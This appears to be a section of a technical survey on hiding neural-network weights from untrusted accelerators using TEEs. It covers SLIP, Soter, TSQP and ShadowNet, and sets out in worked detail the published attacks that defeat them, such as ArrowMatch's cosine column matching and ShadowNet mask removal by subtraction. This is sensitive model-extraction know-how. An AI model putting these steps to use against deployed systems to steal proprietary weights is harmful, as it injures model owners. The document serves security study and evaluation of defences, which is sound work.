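Earlier two-party computation systems sent over 6 GB between the clouds to classify one image with ResNet-32, a fairly small network. Otak's processing and network costs, converted to dollars, were 5.4 to 385 times lower than those of earlier two-party systems. Nawaz and colleagues cite another system that ran inference entirely in a TEE with less than 20% overhead. Otak has the advantage of not depending on a single TEE. It assumes that both clouds follow the protocol and only try to learn from what they see.

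### Keeping the strongest part of the weights secret

*SLIP* (Refael, Hakim et al., 2024) avoids a second accelerator by splitting W into a small part S and a large remainder E, so that W = S + E. The trusted side, which can be a cloud server or a TEE, keeps S, and the accelerator receives E unencrypted.

S consists of the k strongest components of W's singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of components, each a column multiplied by a row, ordered from strongest to weakest. This works like a low-rank mask with R = −S, except that the mask comes from the weights and is not random. Computing xS takes little computation for the same reason as with any low-rank mask. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with k = 50, it takes 409,600 multiplications, compared with 16.8 million for xW.

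SLIP splits only the layers designated as critical and leaves the others entirely on the device. For each split layer, the trusted side sends x + r, receives (x + r)E, subtracts the prepared rE, adds xS and applies the activation function. Jain and colleagues prove that, with truly random masks, the accelerator's view of this exchange reveals nothing beyond the model's input and output and E itself. Their proof builds a simulator that produces an indistinguishable view from those three things alone.

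The theorem does not establish how much E reveals. Jain and colleagues assume that the split is "safe", meaning that any attacker who can build a good surrogate with E could build one about as good from queries alone. Refael and colleagues offer experiments as evidence for this assumption. In Llama 2 7B, Phi-2 and GPT-2 Small, removing fewer than ten components from one type of layer in a single block sometimes raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from about 10 to the thousands.

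A badly damaged model may still be easy to repair, so Refael and colleagues also fine-tuned the exposed part of Phi-2 on a public dataset for ten passes. Splits that left 92 to 97.5% of the computation on the device resisted recovery, but recovery became easier when more of the model was exposed. This was one fairly simple attack, and if a model was fine-tuned from a public base model, an attacker could also try replacing the hidden part with the base model's strongest components.

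The exposed components also reveal information about the hidden ones, because the components' columns are perpendicular to one another, and so are their rows. If the trusted side hides only one component of a matrix 4,096 wide, the attacker can work out the missing direction from the 4,095 exposed ones. Refael and colleagues prove this and therefore require k, the number of hidden components, to be greater than one.

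The same geometry also weakens the protection when k is larger. If 50 components of a full-rank square matrix are hidden, an attacker can use E to find the 50-dimensional spaces that contain the missing columns and rows. Only a 50-by-50 table remains unknown, which has 2,500 numbers instead of the 409,600 that the TEE stores. Rounding in E would make these spaces less precise, but an attacker with some labeled examples would have far fewer numbers to fit than in ordinary fine-tuning.

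SLIP's trusted side does little online work. In a simulation based on Llama 2, with 70 of 224 layers split, it did 1.5% of the operations. The total time was 222 milliseconds, including 71 for transferring data to and from a cloud server. That transfer time looks far too low. By the paper's formula, the two sides exchange about 18.5 million numbers, or 74 MB, which would take about three seconds at the assumed 25 MB per second. The estimate also counts the network's 35-millisecond delay only once, although each of the 70 layers needs its own exchange. A TEE in the same machine as the accelerator would avoid most of this communication time.

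As with Slalom, the offline phase makes the trusted side do more total work on the split layers than if it ran them itself. The trusted side also has to keep their original weights.

### Computing on encrypted weights

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A TEE could encrypt W once, give it to the accelerator and decrypt the results. This needs only one accelerator, and secrecy depends on standard cryptographic assumptions. Tramèr and Boneh considered the same method for inputs and rejected it because computing the layer directly in the TEE would be faster. They put the throughput of Gazelle, a 2018 system that uses homomorphic encryption, at no more than a thousandth of the TEE's. Hardware and encryption schemes have improved since then, but in 2026 Saini and colleagues still described the method as often too slow for language models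 that must respond quickly.

Cryptographic obfuscation would let a device run a model without being able to read it, even without a TEE, but its overhead is much higher still. For a function that only checks whether 32 bits are all 1, Jain and colleagues cite estimates of 23.5 minutes to prepare the obfuscated version, 11.6 GB to store it and 77 seconds to run it once.

All these approaches aim for the exact result, although those that work over a finite field are exact only for the quantized network. They differ in whether they lack cheap restoration or freedom from leakage, and in what they assume:

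| Approach | What it lacks | What secrecy depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Dense random mask, one accelerator | Cheap restoration | Nothing beyond the TEE and good randomness |
| Sparse or low-rank mask | Freedom from leakage | The attacker failing to separate the mask from the weights |
| Trapdoored mask | Neither, if the assumption holds | An unproven hardness assumption |
| Goten | Neither, but it needs three servers | No two operators sharing data |
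| Otak | Low overall cost | The two clouds not sharing data |
| SLIP | Freedom from leakage | The exposed remainder being of little use |
| Homomorphic encryption | Low overall cost | Standard cryptographic assumptions |

Most schemes for customers' devices use structured masks and accept some leakage. Zhou and colleagues therefore define security as a game. The attacker gets a fixed number of masked versions of W and a fixed number of labeled examples, and wins by building a good enough surrogate model. The definition covers every efficient attack, but researchers can test a scheme only against the attacks they know.

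## Scaling and permuting the weights

Scaling and permutation are the two ways of disguising the weights that take the least computation. They multiply the weights instead of adding a mask to them, so the TEE has no xR to compute. Zhou and colleagues write such a disguise as W̃ = WT, where T is a secret invertible matrix. The accelerator returns xWT, and the TEE applies T⁻¹ to get xW. Applying a dense T⁻¹ would take as much work as the layer itself, so scaling and permutation use a T whose inverse takes very little work to apply.

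### How the TEE undoes them

Scaling multiplies the weights by secret numbers. The simplest version uses one number μ for the whole matrix, so W̃ = μW, and the TEE divides every output by μ. Column scaling, used in the first section's example, multiplies each column by its own number, so T is a diagonal matrix D with entries d₁, …, dₙ. Both versions take one division per output, which is mn divisions for m input rows and n columns.

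Permutation puts the columns of W in a secret order. T is a permutation matrix Π, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. The TEE moves the outputs back to their proper places, which requires copying memory but no arithmetic. In the same example, where xW was (10, 4), if the TEE had swapped the two columns of W, the accelerator would have returned (4, 10) and the TEE would have swapped the numbers back.

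The secrets are also much smaller than the weights. A 768-by-768 layer has 589,824 weights, but scaling its columns takes only 768 secret numbers, and permuting them takes a list of 768 positions. There are about 10^1,884 ways to order 768 columns, so an attacker cannot try them all.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Arrows*, compared eight earlier schemes for hiding weights. In seven of them, the TEE's restoration work grows linearly with the layer's width, while the work of the full multiplication grows quadratically. Most of the seven rely on scaling, permutation or both. TransLinkGuard draws a separate permutation for each layer, CoreGuard uses one permutation throughout the network, and Tempo combines permutation with scaling.

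### Soter's secret scalars

Soter assigns one secret number, or scalar, to each operator. An operator is a single step of the network, such as a convolution, a fully connected layer or an activation function. The method relies on a property that Shen and colleagues call associativity. An operator F is associative if

μ⁻¹ · F(μx) = F(x),

which means that scaling the input scales the output by the same amount. Every linear layer without a bias term (a constant added to the output) has this property, and scaling its weights has the same effect as scaling its input. ReLU and max pooling, which keeps the largest number in each small patch of an image, have it for positive μ. The sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, does not.

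Because ReLU and pooling are associative, the GPU can run several operators in a row before the TEE restores the output. Suppose the GPU runs a convolution whose weights are multiplied by 5, then a ReLU, then a fully connected layer whose weights are multiplied by 3. The result is 15 times the true one, and the TEE divides it by 15. Under Slalom, the TEE would have had to apply the ReLU itself after the convolution.

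The enclave goes through the network once and gives each associative operator an 80% chance of moving to the GPU. Operators that are not associative stay in the enclave. A customer whose GPU has little free memory can choose a lower percentage. The first two operators always stay in the enclave so that the attacker does not know the input to the first operator on the GPU. This secrecy helps the enclave mix test inputs with the real ones to check the GPU's results.

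Soter also replaces its scalars periodically, preparing new copies of the weights when the processor is idle. Shen and colleagues base the schedule on the theory of the Hill cipher, an old method of encrypting text by matrix multiplication. An operator whose weight matrix has size n gets a new scalar after n² inferences. If n is the width of the matrix, a 768-wide layer would keep the same scalar for 589,824 inferences.

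### Soter's speed and accuracy

Shen and colleagues tested Soter on six networks, using a server with an Intel E3-1280 v6 processor and an NVIDIA 2080 Ti GPU. They averaged the time per inference over 10,000 inputs. These are their results for three of the networks, in milliseconds:

| Network | Enclave | GPU | Transfers | Integrity checks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.65 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 2.88 |
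| VGG19 | 25.38 | 14.24 | 0.83 | 4.56 | 45.01 |
| Transformer | 439.52 | 204.93 | 41.52 | 73.77 | 759.74 |

The enclave accounts for more than half of the total in each case. It runs about a fifth of the associative operators and also scales and restores values. MLCapsule, which runs the whole network in the enclave, took 1.21 to 4.29 times as long as Soter. Soter took 1.03 to 1.27 times as long as AegisDNN, which leaves the less critical layers undisguised on the GPU and does not check the GPU's results.

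Moving more operators to the GPU usually made Soter faster, but for VGG19, moving 20% of them could be slower than moving 10%. At such low percentages, the operators on the GPU were scattered through the network, and the extra trips between the enclave and the GPU could take more time than the faster computation saved.

Soter kept the accuracy of the unprotected networks. Scaling works on ordinary floating-point numbers, so Soter does not need the quantization that Slalom's masks require. Another system, eNNclave, replaces the weights on the GPU with weights from a public model, and lost 1% to 5.5% in accuracy on VGG19. If Soter's scaled values grew too large for the number format, the enclave would detect an infinite result and choose a smaller scalar, but Shen and colleagues saw no such overflow in their tests.

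### What one scalar leaves visible

Shen and colleagues claim that Soter is semantically secure, meaning that an attacker who sees the disguised weights cannot feasibly learn anything significant about the originals. They argue that the attacker cannot determine the scalars. But multiplying all the weights by the same scalar preserves every ratio between them. If the TEE multiplies the columns (3, 4) and (1, 2) by 5, the accelerator holds (15, 20) and (5, 10). The attacker can see that the first weight is three-quarters of the second and three times the third, and needs only the scalar to recover the whole matrix.

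This is not semantically secure, because an attacker with two candidate weight matrices could tell which one the TEE had scaled, unless one was a multiple of the other. Replacing the scalar doesn't help, because each new copy of the weights is a multiple of the previous one. An attacker who knows a single nonzero weight can find the scalar by dividing the weight's masked value by its true value.

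In some networks the attacker would not need the scalars. If the GPU's result is 15 times the true one, all of a classifier's scores are 15 times too large, and the same class still has the highest score. An attacker who had every layer of a simple ReLU network in scaled form could therefore use the network without undoing the scaling. Bias terms and connections that skip layers complicate this for most real networks. Soter also keeps about a fifth of the layers in the enclave, so the attacker has to find a substitute for them.

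A public base model helps with both problems. In *LoRO*, Xiong, Sun and colleagues estimate the scalar by comparing the variance of the masked weights with that of the public ones. Variance measures how widely the weights are spread, and multiplying the weights by μ multiplies their variance by μ². If the masked weights have 25 times the variance of the public ones, μ is about 5. This works because fine-tuning changes the variance very little.

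In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) built a surrogate from the layers Soter exposed, filling in the missing ones from a public model with the same architecture. They then trained the surrogate on answers from the protected model, within the usual 1% limit on labeled examples. They tested AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG16 on four image datasets each. Surrogates built against Soter averaged 3.76 times the accuracy of the black-box baseline, compared with 4.28 times when the whole network was exposed.

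The results varied widely. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, the surrogate reached 79.28%, close to the unprotected model's 81.63% and far above the baseline of 15.41%. For AlexNet on the STL10 image dataset, it reached only 37.60%, compared with 76.55% for the unprotected model and a baseline of 15.26%. Soter had the lowest average leakage of the five schemes in the study, but it also kept the most layers in the enclave.

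Shen and colleagues had run their own theft test on VGG19 and a Transformer, and found that Soter protected them about as well as running the whole network in the enclave. Their attacker had more data, with synthetic examples amounting to 10% of the training set. But it filled in every unknown weight with a small random number and had no public model, which is the most useful thing a real attacker could add.

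### TSQP: scaling a retrained model

Four of the five researchers who wrote *LoRO* had also worked on TSQP, which appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025. TSQP is for quantized networks, which store weights as whole numbers with a scale factor s. It gives the whole numbers to the accelerator and keeps s in the TEE, which multiplies the accelerator's results by s.

The TEE has so little to do that this disguise is nearly free. Wang and colleagues timed several schemes on an Intel Core i7-8700 with SGX and an NVIDIA GTX 1080. They compared TSQP with Slalom, which leaves the weights undisguised:

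| Model | All in the enclave | Slalom | TSQP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 778 ms | 227 ms | 230 ms |
| GPT2-Base | 1,779 ms | 485 ms | 493 ms |
| GPT2-XL | 23,290 ms | 4,341 ms | 4,382 ms |

Hiding s alone would leave the ratios between weights visible, apart from rounding. TSQP therefore retrains the model before deployment, adding a term to the training objective that pushes the private weights away from those of the public base model. This is meant to keep the attacker from benefiting by comparing the two models.

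The developer has to balance this term against accuracy. The model works well because it reuses what the base model learned, so pushing its weights too far from the base model's makes it less accurate. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt TSQP, they searched for the setting that best met the accuracy requirement, and the weights at that setting were still close enough to the base model's for an attack to work. The retraining also means that TSQP takes much more compute to train than the other schemes.

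### Column directions and ArrowMatch

Column scaling hides more than Soter's single scalar because it also hides the ratios between weights in different columns. Adding a permutation hides which column is which. But neither changes the direction of each column.

A column of weights can be pictured as an arrow from the origin. The column (3, 4) goes 3 units across and 4 units up. Multiplying it by 5 gives (15, 20), a longer arrow that points the same way. Moving the column to another position in the matrix doesn't change the arrow. The cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how closely their directions agree. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

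ArrowMatch, the attack in *Game of Arrows*, exploits this by comparing the masked columns with those of the public base model. Fine-tuning changes the columns' directions very little. Wang and colleagues measured the cosine distance (one minus the cosine) between private and public columns in three models and four datasets. The average distance between a private column and the public column it came from was 0.0006, compared with 0.80 for the second-closest public column and 0.995, or almost perpendicular, for a randomly chosen one.

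The attacker first matches each masked column to the public column most similar to it by cosine. This reveals the secret order. The attacker then rescales each masked column to the length of its public match and trains the resulting model on a small labeled set, which corrects the remaining errors in length.

For example, suppose the public base model has the columns (1, 2) and (3, 1), and fine-tuning changes them to (1.1, 2) and (2.9, 1.1). The TEE multiplies the first private column by 0.2 and the second by 5, then swaps them. The accelerator holds (14.5, 5.5) and (0.22, 0.4). These numbers look nothing like the public ones, but the cosines reveal the match:

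| Masked column | Cosine with (1, 2) | Cosine with (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (14.5, 5.5) | 0.735 | 0.999 |
| (0.22, 0.4) | 0.999 | 0.734 |

The attacker now knows that the columns are swapped. The public column (3, 1) has length 3.16 and the masked column (14.5, 5.5) has length 15.51, so the attacker multiplies the masked column by 3.16/15.51, or about 0.204. The result is (2.96, 1.12), compared with the true column (2.9, 1.1). The same calculation for the other column gives (1.08, 1.96) instead of (1.1, 2). Both estimates have exactly the right direction and are about 2% off in length.

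Real layers are easier to match than this example because unrelated columns with hundreds of entries are almost perpendicular. The large number of possible orders doesn't protect the weights, because the attacker can match each column separately. Matching a layer of 768 columns takes 768 × 768 = 589,824 cosines, which a GPU can compute in well under a second.

Wang and colleagues tested ArrowMatch on BERT-Base, GPT2-Base, the image classifier ViT-Base and GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They used seven datasets in all, three of images and four of text, and kept to the same 1% limit on labeled data. The attack faced Soter, TSQP, TransLinkGuard, Tempo and ShadowNet, which combines scaling and permutation with an added mask. These are the surrogates' accuracies in four of the twelve combinations of model and dataset:

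| Model and task | Black-box baseline | Soter | TSQP | TransLinkGuard | No protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, CIFAR-100 | 44.08% | 87.77% | 86.77% | 89.89% | 92.76% |
| BERT-Base, MNLI | 56.48% | 83.16% | 82.73% | 83.58% | 83.91% |
| GPT2-Base, MNLI | 42.64% | 79.93% | 73.29% | 81.15% | 81.15% |
| GPT2-XL, SST-2 | 66.97% | 94.72% | 95.18% | 94.95% | 94.95% |

Across all twelve combinations and five schemes, the surrogates averaged 1.67 times the black-box baseline, compared with 1.70 times for an unprotected model. The ratios are lower than in Zhang and colleagues' study mainly because the baselines are higher, which limits how far the surrogates can exceed them.

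Soter gained very little from keeping 20% of the weights in the enclave. Its average of 1.68 was the same as TransLinkGuard's, and TSQP did slightly better at 1.64. TSQP's retraining helped most for GPT2-Base on MNLI, where the surrogate was almost 8 points less accurate than the unprotected model but still more than 30 points more accurate than the black-box baseline.

The ArrowMatch attack recovered the correct position of every column in BERT-Base and GPT2-Base and of at least 99.98% of the columns in ViT-Base. It also recovered the column lengths with more than 98% accuracy.

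Several earlier papers had tested their schemes only against an attacker who fine-tunes the masked weights directly. This weak attack fell below the baseline in tests by Zhou and colleagues, and when Wang and colleagues ran it, the surrogates averaged 0.64 times the baseline, close to random guessing.

The attack also works on models fine-tuned with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small low-rank addition to them. On CIFAR-100 and SST-2, ArrowMatch reached 1.66 to 1.70 times the baseline against the five schemes, compared with 1.75 times without protection. Wang and colleagues responded with ArrowCloak, a scheme that also adds a secret column to each column of the weights to change its direction.

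Xiong and colleagues recover permutations by comparing a masked layer's outputs with the public model's and pairing them using the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the best one-to-one pairing. They report that their attack, which also covers scaling and added masks, reached 3.37 times the black-box accuracy against existing schemes. Saini and colleagues use chosen queries to recover permutations from systems that reuse precomputed masks.

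### Models without a public base

ArrowMatch depends on the attacker finding the public model from which the private one was fine-tuned. Wang and colleagues assume that this is usually possible, because most developers cannot afford to train a large model from scratch. The attacker also needs some labeled data, and the TEE must not have shuffled the rows as well as the columns, because the cosines would then compare the wrong entries.

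Wang and colleagues suggest that scaling and permutation "may also be viable" for a model trained from scratch. They did not test this, and whether it works probably depends on which disguise is used.

Soter's single scalar would protect a model trained from scratch only slightly better than one derived from a public model. The attacker already knows each exposed matrix except for one scaling factor, and could search for that factor by trying values and comparing the model's answers with the true ones. The lack of a public model would matter more for the layers that stay in the enclave, because the attacker would have to train them from random weights.

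Column scaling would leave 768 unknown numbers in a layer of 589,824 weights, about 0.13% as many unknowns as before. An attacker with labeled data could try to fit them while keeping the column directions fixed, which should be much easier than training the layer from scratch.

The security of permutation depends most on there being no public model. Without one, the attacker has no reference to match the columns against one at a time to recover their original order. The masked weights would still reveal every column's values, but it is an open question whether an attacker could work out the order by querying the protected model.

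## ShadowNet's transformed filters and how its masks were removed

Scaling and permutation leave the direction of each column visible. Adding a secret column to each one would hide the direction, but a dense mask of this kind normally requires as much computation in the TEE as the layer itself. *ShadowNet*, by Zhichuang Sun and colleagues (first version 2020, final version at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2023), describes a way to reduce this work for image networks on phones. It gives the accelerator both the masks and the masked weights, shuffled together, and relies on an attacker not knowing which is which.

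### Transforming a convolution

Each filter in a convolutional layer is a block of weights that produces one output channel, so it corresponds to one column of W in an ordinary linear layer. ShadowNet first converts weights and inputs to integers modulo a prime, as Slalom does.

In the basic form of the disguise, each filter wᵢ gets its own secret scalar λᵢ and its own random mask filter fᵢ of the same shape:

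ŵᵢ = λᵢwᵢ + fᵢ

To restore the output, the TEE has to subtract what fᵢ alone would have produced and then divide by λᵢ. Convolving fᵢ in the TEE would bring back the cost of a dense mask, so ShadowNet uses only a few mask filters, shares them among the weight filters and has the accelerator convolve them too. Before shipping the model, the developer prepares each layer in three steps:

1. Draw a small set of random mask filters. The obfuscation ratio r sets how many filters the accelerator will hold for each original one. At r = 1.2, the value that Sun and colleagues use, a layer with 64 filters gets 12 mask filters, for a total of 76.
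2. Multiply each weight filter by its scalar and add one of the 12 mask filters, chosen at random. Several weight filters end up with the same mask.
3. Put the 64 masked filters and the 12 mask filters in one list and shuffle it.

The accelerator receives the 76 shuffled filters. The TEE keeps the scalars, the shuffled order and a record of which mask went with which filter.

Take an input x = (2, 1) and two filters, (3, 4) and (1, 2), so that the true outputs are 10 and 4. Let the scalars be 5 and 3, and let both filters share the mask (50, 30), with all arithmetic modulo 101. The masked filters are (15, 20) + (50, 30) = (65, 50) and (3, 6) + (50, 30) = (53, 36). The accelerator holds three filters in a secret order and returns one output for each:

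| Filter on the accelerator | Output for x = (2, 1) | What the TEE knows about it |
|---|---|---|
| (53, 36) | 142, or 41 modulo 101 | second filter, scaled by 3 |
| (50, 30) | 130, or 29 modulo 101 | the mask |
| (65, 50) | 180, or 79 modulo 101 | first filter, scaled by 5 |

The TEE computes (79 − 29)/5 = 10 and (41 − 29)/3 = 4, the true outputs.

For each output value, the TEE does one subtraction and one multiplication by the inverse of a scalar. If the TEE computed the mask's output itself, it would need 576 multiplications per value for 3 × 3 filters on a 64-channel input. The accelerator does about 20% more work than for the unprotected layer. However, this scheme puts the masks outside the TEE, where only the shuffle keeps the attacker from recognizing them.

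The TEE also masks the layer inputs as in Slalom, and the attack described below does not touch that part of the design.

### Other kinds of linear layer

A pointwise convolution has 1×1 filters, so it only combines channels. ShadowNet treats it like any other convolution. A fully connected layer with n inputs and k outputs is equivalent to a pointwise convolution with k filters of n weights each, and ShadowNet handles it the same way.

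Depthwise convolution, which MobileNet uses, needs a different method because each filter reads only its own input channel. The developer multiplies each filter by a scalar and shuffles the filters but adds no masks. For every input, the TEE shuffles the channels in the same order and divides each one by its filter's scalar. The scalars cancel, so the accelerator returns the true outputs in shuffled order, apart from the effect of the input mask.

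The accelerator can therefore read each depthwise filter up to a single multiplier. Matching these filters to a public model by direction is probably less reliable than matching wide columns, because a 3 × 3 filter has only nine weights, so unrelated filters may point in similar directions.

### The prototype on a phone chip

Sun and colleagues built ShadowNet on TensorFlow Lite, a library for running networks on phones, and OP-TEE, an open-source operating system for TrustZone's Secure World. They used a HiKey960 development board with a Kirin 960 phone processor and a Mali-G71 GPU. Linear layers ran in the Normal World and everything else ran in the Secure World, where ShadowNet's own code was about 2,100 lines of C.

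They tested five image networks at r = 1.2:

| Network | Original linear weights | Transformed weights on the accelerator | Other data, mostly masks, for the TEE | Time to generate input masks for 100 inferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 17 MB | 20 MB | 37 MB | 97.3 s |
| ResNet-44 | 2.4 MB | 2.9 MB | 3.3 MB | 20.3 s |
| MiniVGG | 20 MB | 24 MB | 2 MB | 2.2 s |
| ResNet-404 | 24.7 MB | 29.8 MB | 29.7 MB | 127.9 s |
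| YOLOv4-tiny | 22.6 MB | 27.1 MB | 40.5 MB | 25.5 s |

ShadowNet lengthened inference by 60% to 160%, or 5 to 451 milliseconds. A demonstration app running MobileNet slowed from about six images per second to two and a half. Loading fresh input masks into the TEE took roughly half of MobileNet's 400 milliseconds per image. The masks are as large as the values that pass between layers, so MobileNet, which has many channels and small filters, needs far more mask data than MiniVGG, even though its weights take up less space.

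Generating MobileNet's masks took almost a second per inference, longer than the inference itself. Storing masks for 100 images in advance would also take about 3.7 GB, more than the board's 3 GB of memory.

Moving the linear layers from the CPU to the GPU cut the protected networks' running time by only 2% to 9%. The board's GPU was only about twice as fast as its CPU on ordinary networks, and each switch between the TEE and the GPU required setting up a new GPU job.

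The code inside the TEE also needed a lot of optimization. For MobileNet, it initially took 1,500 milliseconds, excluding the loading of masks. Speeding up the square root, which the normalization layers use constantly, cut this to 300 milliseconds, and further changes cut it to 81.

ShadowNet's clearer gain was in memory. Running MiniVGG unmodified needs at least 44 MB of working memory, while ShadowNet needed 4 MB in the TEE. The figures were 10 MB and 5 MB for ResNet-44, and 61 MB and 48 MB for MobileNet. The board's standard configuration leaves 14 MB for trusted applications, so Sun and colleagues enlarged the secure memory to 64 MB to fit the bigger networks. They timed the original and protected networks on the CPU and the GPU but did not time a network running entirely in the TEE, so their results do not show how much time outsourcing saves compared with that alternative.

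ShadowNet hardly changed the models' accuracy. The protected MobileNet gave the same top prediction as the original on 99.02% of 50,000 ImageNet images, and the protected ResNet-44 did so on 99.56% of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Raising r from 1 to 2 left MobileNet's accuracy almost unchanged, while its size and running time grew in proportion to r.

### The security argument

*ShadowNet* is designed to prevent an attacker from learning anything about the model except what its answers reveal and some facts about its architecture. As support, Sun and colleagues offer a theorem, a conjecture and an experiment.

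Their theorem states that every set of original filters that could have produced the transformed ones is equally likely from the viewpoint of an attacker who sees everything outside the TEE. They call the collection of these candidates the feasible set, and estimate that it has about 2^268 members for a layer with only 16 filters.

This proof works only if the attacker starts with no reason to prefer some weights to others. Trained weights are mostly small numbers, while nearly all members of the feasible set look like random noise. A public base model narrows the possibilities much further. An attacker who knows either the typical size of trained weights or the base model can discard almost the whole set, however large it is.

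Sun and colleagues list the candidates for a filter by guessing which filters on the accelerator are masks, subtracting one of them from a masked filter and multiplying the result by an arbitrary scalar. In the small example, one correct guess leaves only the multiples of (15, 20) as candidates for the first filter. The shared masks therefore protect a filter only while the attacker cannot tell which filter to subtract.

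Sun and colleagues conjecture that stealing the model from ShadowNet takes about as many queries as stealing it through its answers alone. One reason they give is that an attacker who reuses the transformed filters must still learn the restoration step. In their example, they count this step as a table of 76 × 64 = 4,864 unknown numbers, more than the 1,728 weights in the original filters. But each column of the table has only two nonzero entries, one for the masked filter and one for its mask, and both depend on the same scalar. The attacker therefore needs only 64 scalars and the correct pairing of masked filters with masks.

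For the experiment, they copied the transformed filters of a small CIFAR-10 network into an attacker's model, froze them and trained the remaining layers. They used two methods of stealing a model through its answers:

| Attack | Protected model | Attacker without the filters | Attacker with the transformed filters | Attacker with random filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knockoff, 10,000 queries | 81.6% | 36.6% | 31.1% | 36.2% |
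| MixMatch, 8,000 queries | 98.1% | 95.8% | 92.3% | 92.4% |

The transformed filters were no better than random ones, and Sun and colleagues conclude that they contain no useful information about the originals. The test supports only the weaker conclusion that the filters are useless to an attacker who doesn't try to remove the masks. The test also included no public base model. In the MixMatch test, the attacker without the filters already came within 2.3 points of the protected model, which left little room for the filters to help.

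### Removing the masks by subtraction

Zhang and colleagues published an attack on ShadowNet in the appendix of *No Privacy Left Outside*. The attack works because the accelerator holds each mask both by itself and inside every filter that uses it. Subtracting one filter from another that uses the same mask cancels the mask, whatever its values are.

In the example, the attacker holds (53, 36), (50, 30) and (65, 50). Subtracting (50, 30) from (65, 50) gives (15, 20), which is the first filter times 5. Subtracting it from (53, 36) gives (3, 6), the second filter times 3. Subtracting one masked filter from the other also removes the mask, because (65, 50) − (53, 36) = (12, 14), the difference between the two scaled filters. All the attacker needs to know about (50, 30) is that it was added to both filters.

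In a real layer, the attacker doesn't know which filters share a mask, but can try every pair. Zhang and colleagues noticed that in the first layer of ResNet18, adding the random masks made the variance of the filters about 100 times larger. A difference in which the mask has canceled should therefore have a much smaller variance than one in which it has not. They set the dividing line at 0.01. The possible pairs behave as follows:

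| Pair | What remains after subtraction | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| A masked filter and its own mask | The original filter | Low |
| Two masked filters with the same mask | The difference between two original filters | Low |
| A masked filter and another filter's mask | A filter plus the difference between two masks | High |
| Two masked filters with different masks | Two filters and two masks combined | High |
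| Two mask filters | The difference between two masks | High |

The layer with 76 filters has 2,850 pairs, of which about 232 would have low variance on average. In 64 of these, a filter is paired with its own mask, and in about 168, two filters share a mask. Zhang and colleagues say that the attacker can easily remove the redundant differences. The attacker could, for example, sort the filters into groups that share a mask, treat each member in turn as the mask, and keep the choice whose differences look most like filters of the public base model.

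The attacker still has to put the recovered filters in order. Zhang and colleagues gave each one the position of the nearest filter, by Euclidean distance, in the same layer of the public model. This recovered more than 95% of the positions. The attacker queries the protected model only in the last step, which corrects the remaining errors by training the rebuilt network on that model's answers.

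### The secret scalars

Zhang and colleagues describe ShadowNet as adding masks and shuffling filters but omit its scalars, so their attack experiment does not test the complete design.

Small scalars would not matter much because the mask would still cancel, leaving a filter with the right direction but the wrong length. ArrowMatch can match that filter to the public model by direction.

In the final design, however, a scalar can be any number modulo the prime. Multiplying a small weight by a large scalar wraps it around to an arbitrary value, so the difference no longer has low variance and the 0.01 threshold would not detect it. In the example, a scalar of 40 would turn the filter (3, 4) into (120, 160), or (19, 59) modulo 101, which no longer looks small.

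A modified test could still find it. Quantized weights are small whole numbers, so the attacker can guess one weight, compute the scalar from that guess and check whether that scalar makes all the other weights small too. For (19, 59), guessing that the first weight is 1 makes the second 35, and guessing 2 makes it 70. Guessing 3 makes the second weight 4, which is small, and gives a scalar of 40.

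With Slalom's settings, a weight between −1 and 1 has at most 512 possible nonzero values. Trying all of them on all 2,850 pairs takes about 1.5 million checks, which a modern computer can do easily. A wrong pair would almost never pass, because even the smallest filter in a typical first layer has 27 weights, and all the others would have to come out small by chance. The attacker could use the public model to resolve the remaining ambiguity over the filter's sign and size. Without a public model, the attacker would still recover the filters up to a small multiplier, but not their order.

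### How good the stolen models were

Zhang and colleagues tested ShadowNet on the same networks and datasets as Soter, with the same limits on the attacker. The protected model returned only its chosen label, not its confidence. These are the surrogates' accuracies in six of the twelve main tests:

| Network and dataset | Black-box baseline | ShadowNet | No protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 24.38% | 83.57% | 83.72% |
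| AlexNet, STL10 | 15.26% | 35.98% | 76.55% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 19.88% | 91.58% | 95.91% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 15.41% | 78.51% | 81.63% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 10.93% | 72.85% | 72.78% |
| VGG16, UTKFace | 45.46% | 91.14% | 91.51% |

In ten of the twelve tests, the surrogate came within five points of the one built from unprotected weights. The exceptions were AlexNet on STL10, shown above, and on the face dataset UTKFace, where the gap was 16 points. In both cases the surrogate still beat the black-box baseline by more than 20 points.

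Zhang and colleagues report an average for ShadowNet of 4.28 times the baseline, the same as for an unprotected network. The twelve ShadowNet results they list average 3.98 times, so the published average seems to be a mistake, though it barely affects the conclusion. On two larger networks, ResNet34 and VGG19, they report 4.98 times the baseline with ShadowNet and 5.01 times without protection.

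An attacker could also use the surrogates to tell, with about 70% accuracy, whether a given image had been in the training set. Unprotected weights gave the same accuracy, and guessing would give 50%.

All five networks use ordinary convolutions and fully connected layers, so the experiments don't show how well an attacker could recover MobileNet's depthwise filters.

### Possible repairs

The final version of *ShadowNet* dates from December 2022, before the attack appeared, so it does not address it. Raising the obfuscation ratio would not be enough to stop the attack. At r = 2, each of the 64 filters could have its own mask, but the accelerator would still hold both halves of every pair, and the attacker would have 8,128 pairs to try instead of 2,850.

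Sun and colleagues also suggest a faster variant that transforms only the most sensitive layers. It would expose more private information, since fine-tuning spreads that information through the whole network.

Zhang and colleagues built a new system, TEESlice, instead of repairing the masks. It puts only a public model's weights on the GPU and trains small private additions that stay in the TEE. Surrogate models built against it reached about 1.2 times the black-box baseline, and the TEE did about 5% of the computation on average. TEESlice cannot protect a model that is already trained, because the developer has to train the model this way from the start. Li and colleagues, who extended this work, attribute the weakness of permutation to the fact that it leaves the weight values unchanged.

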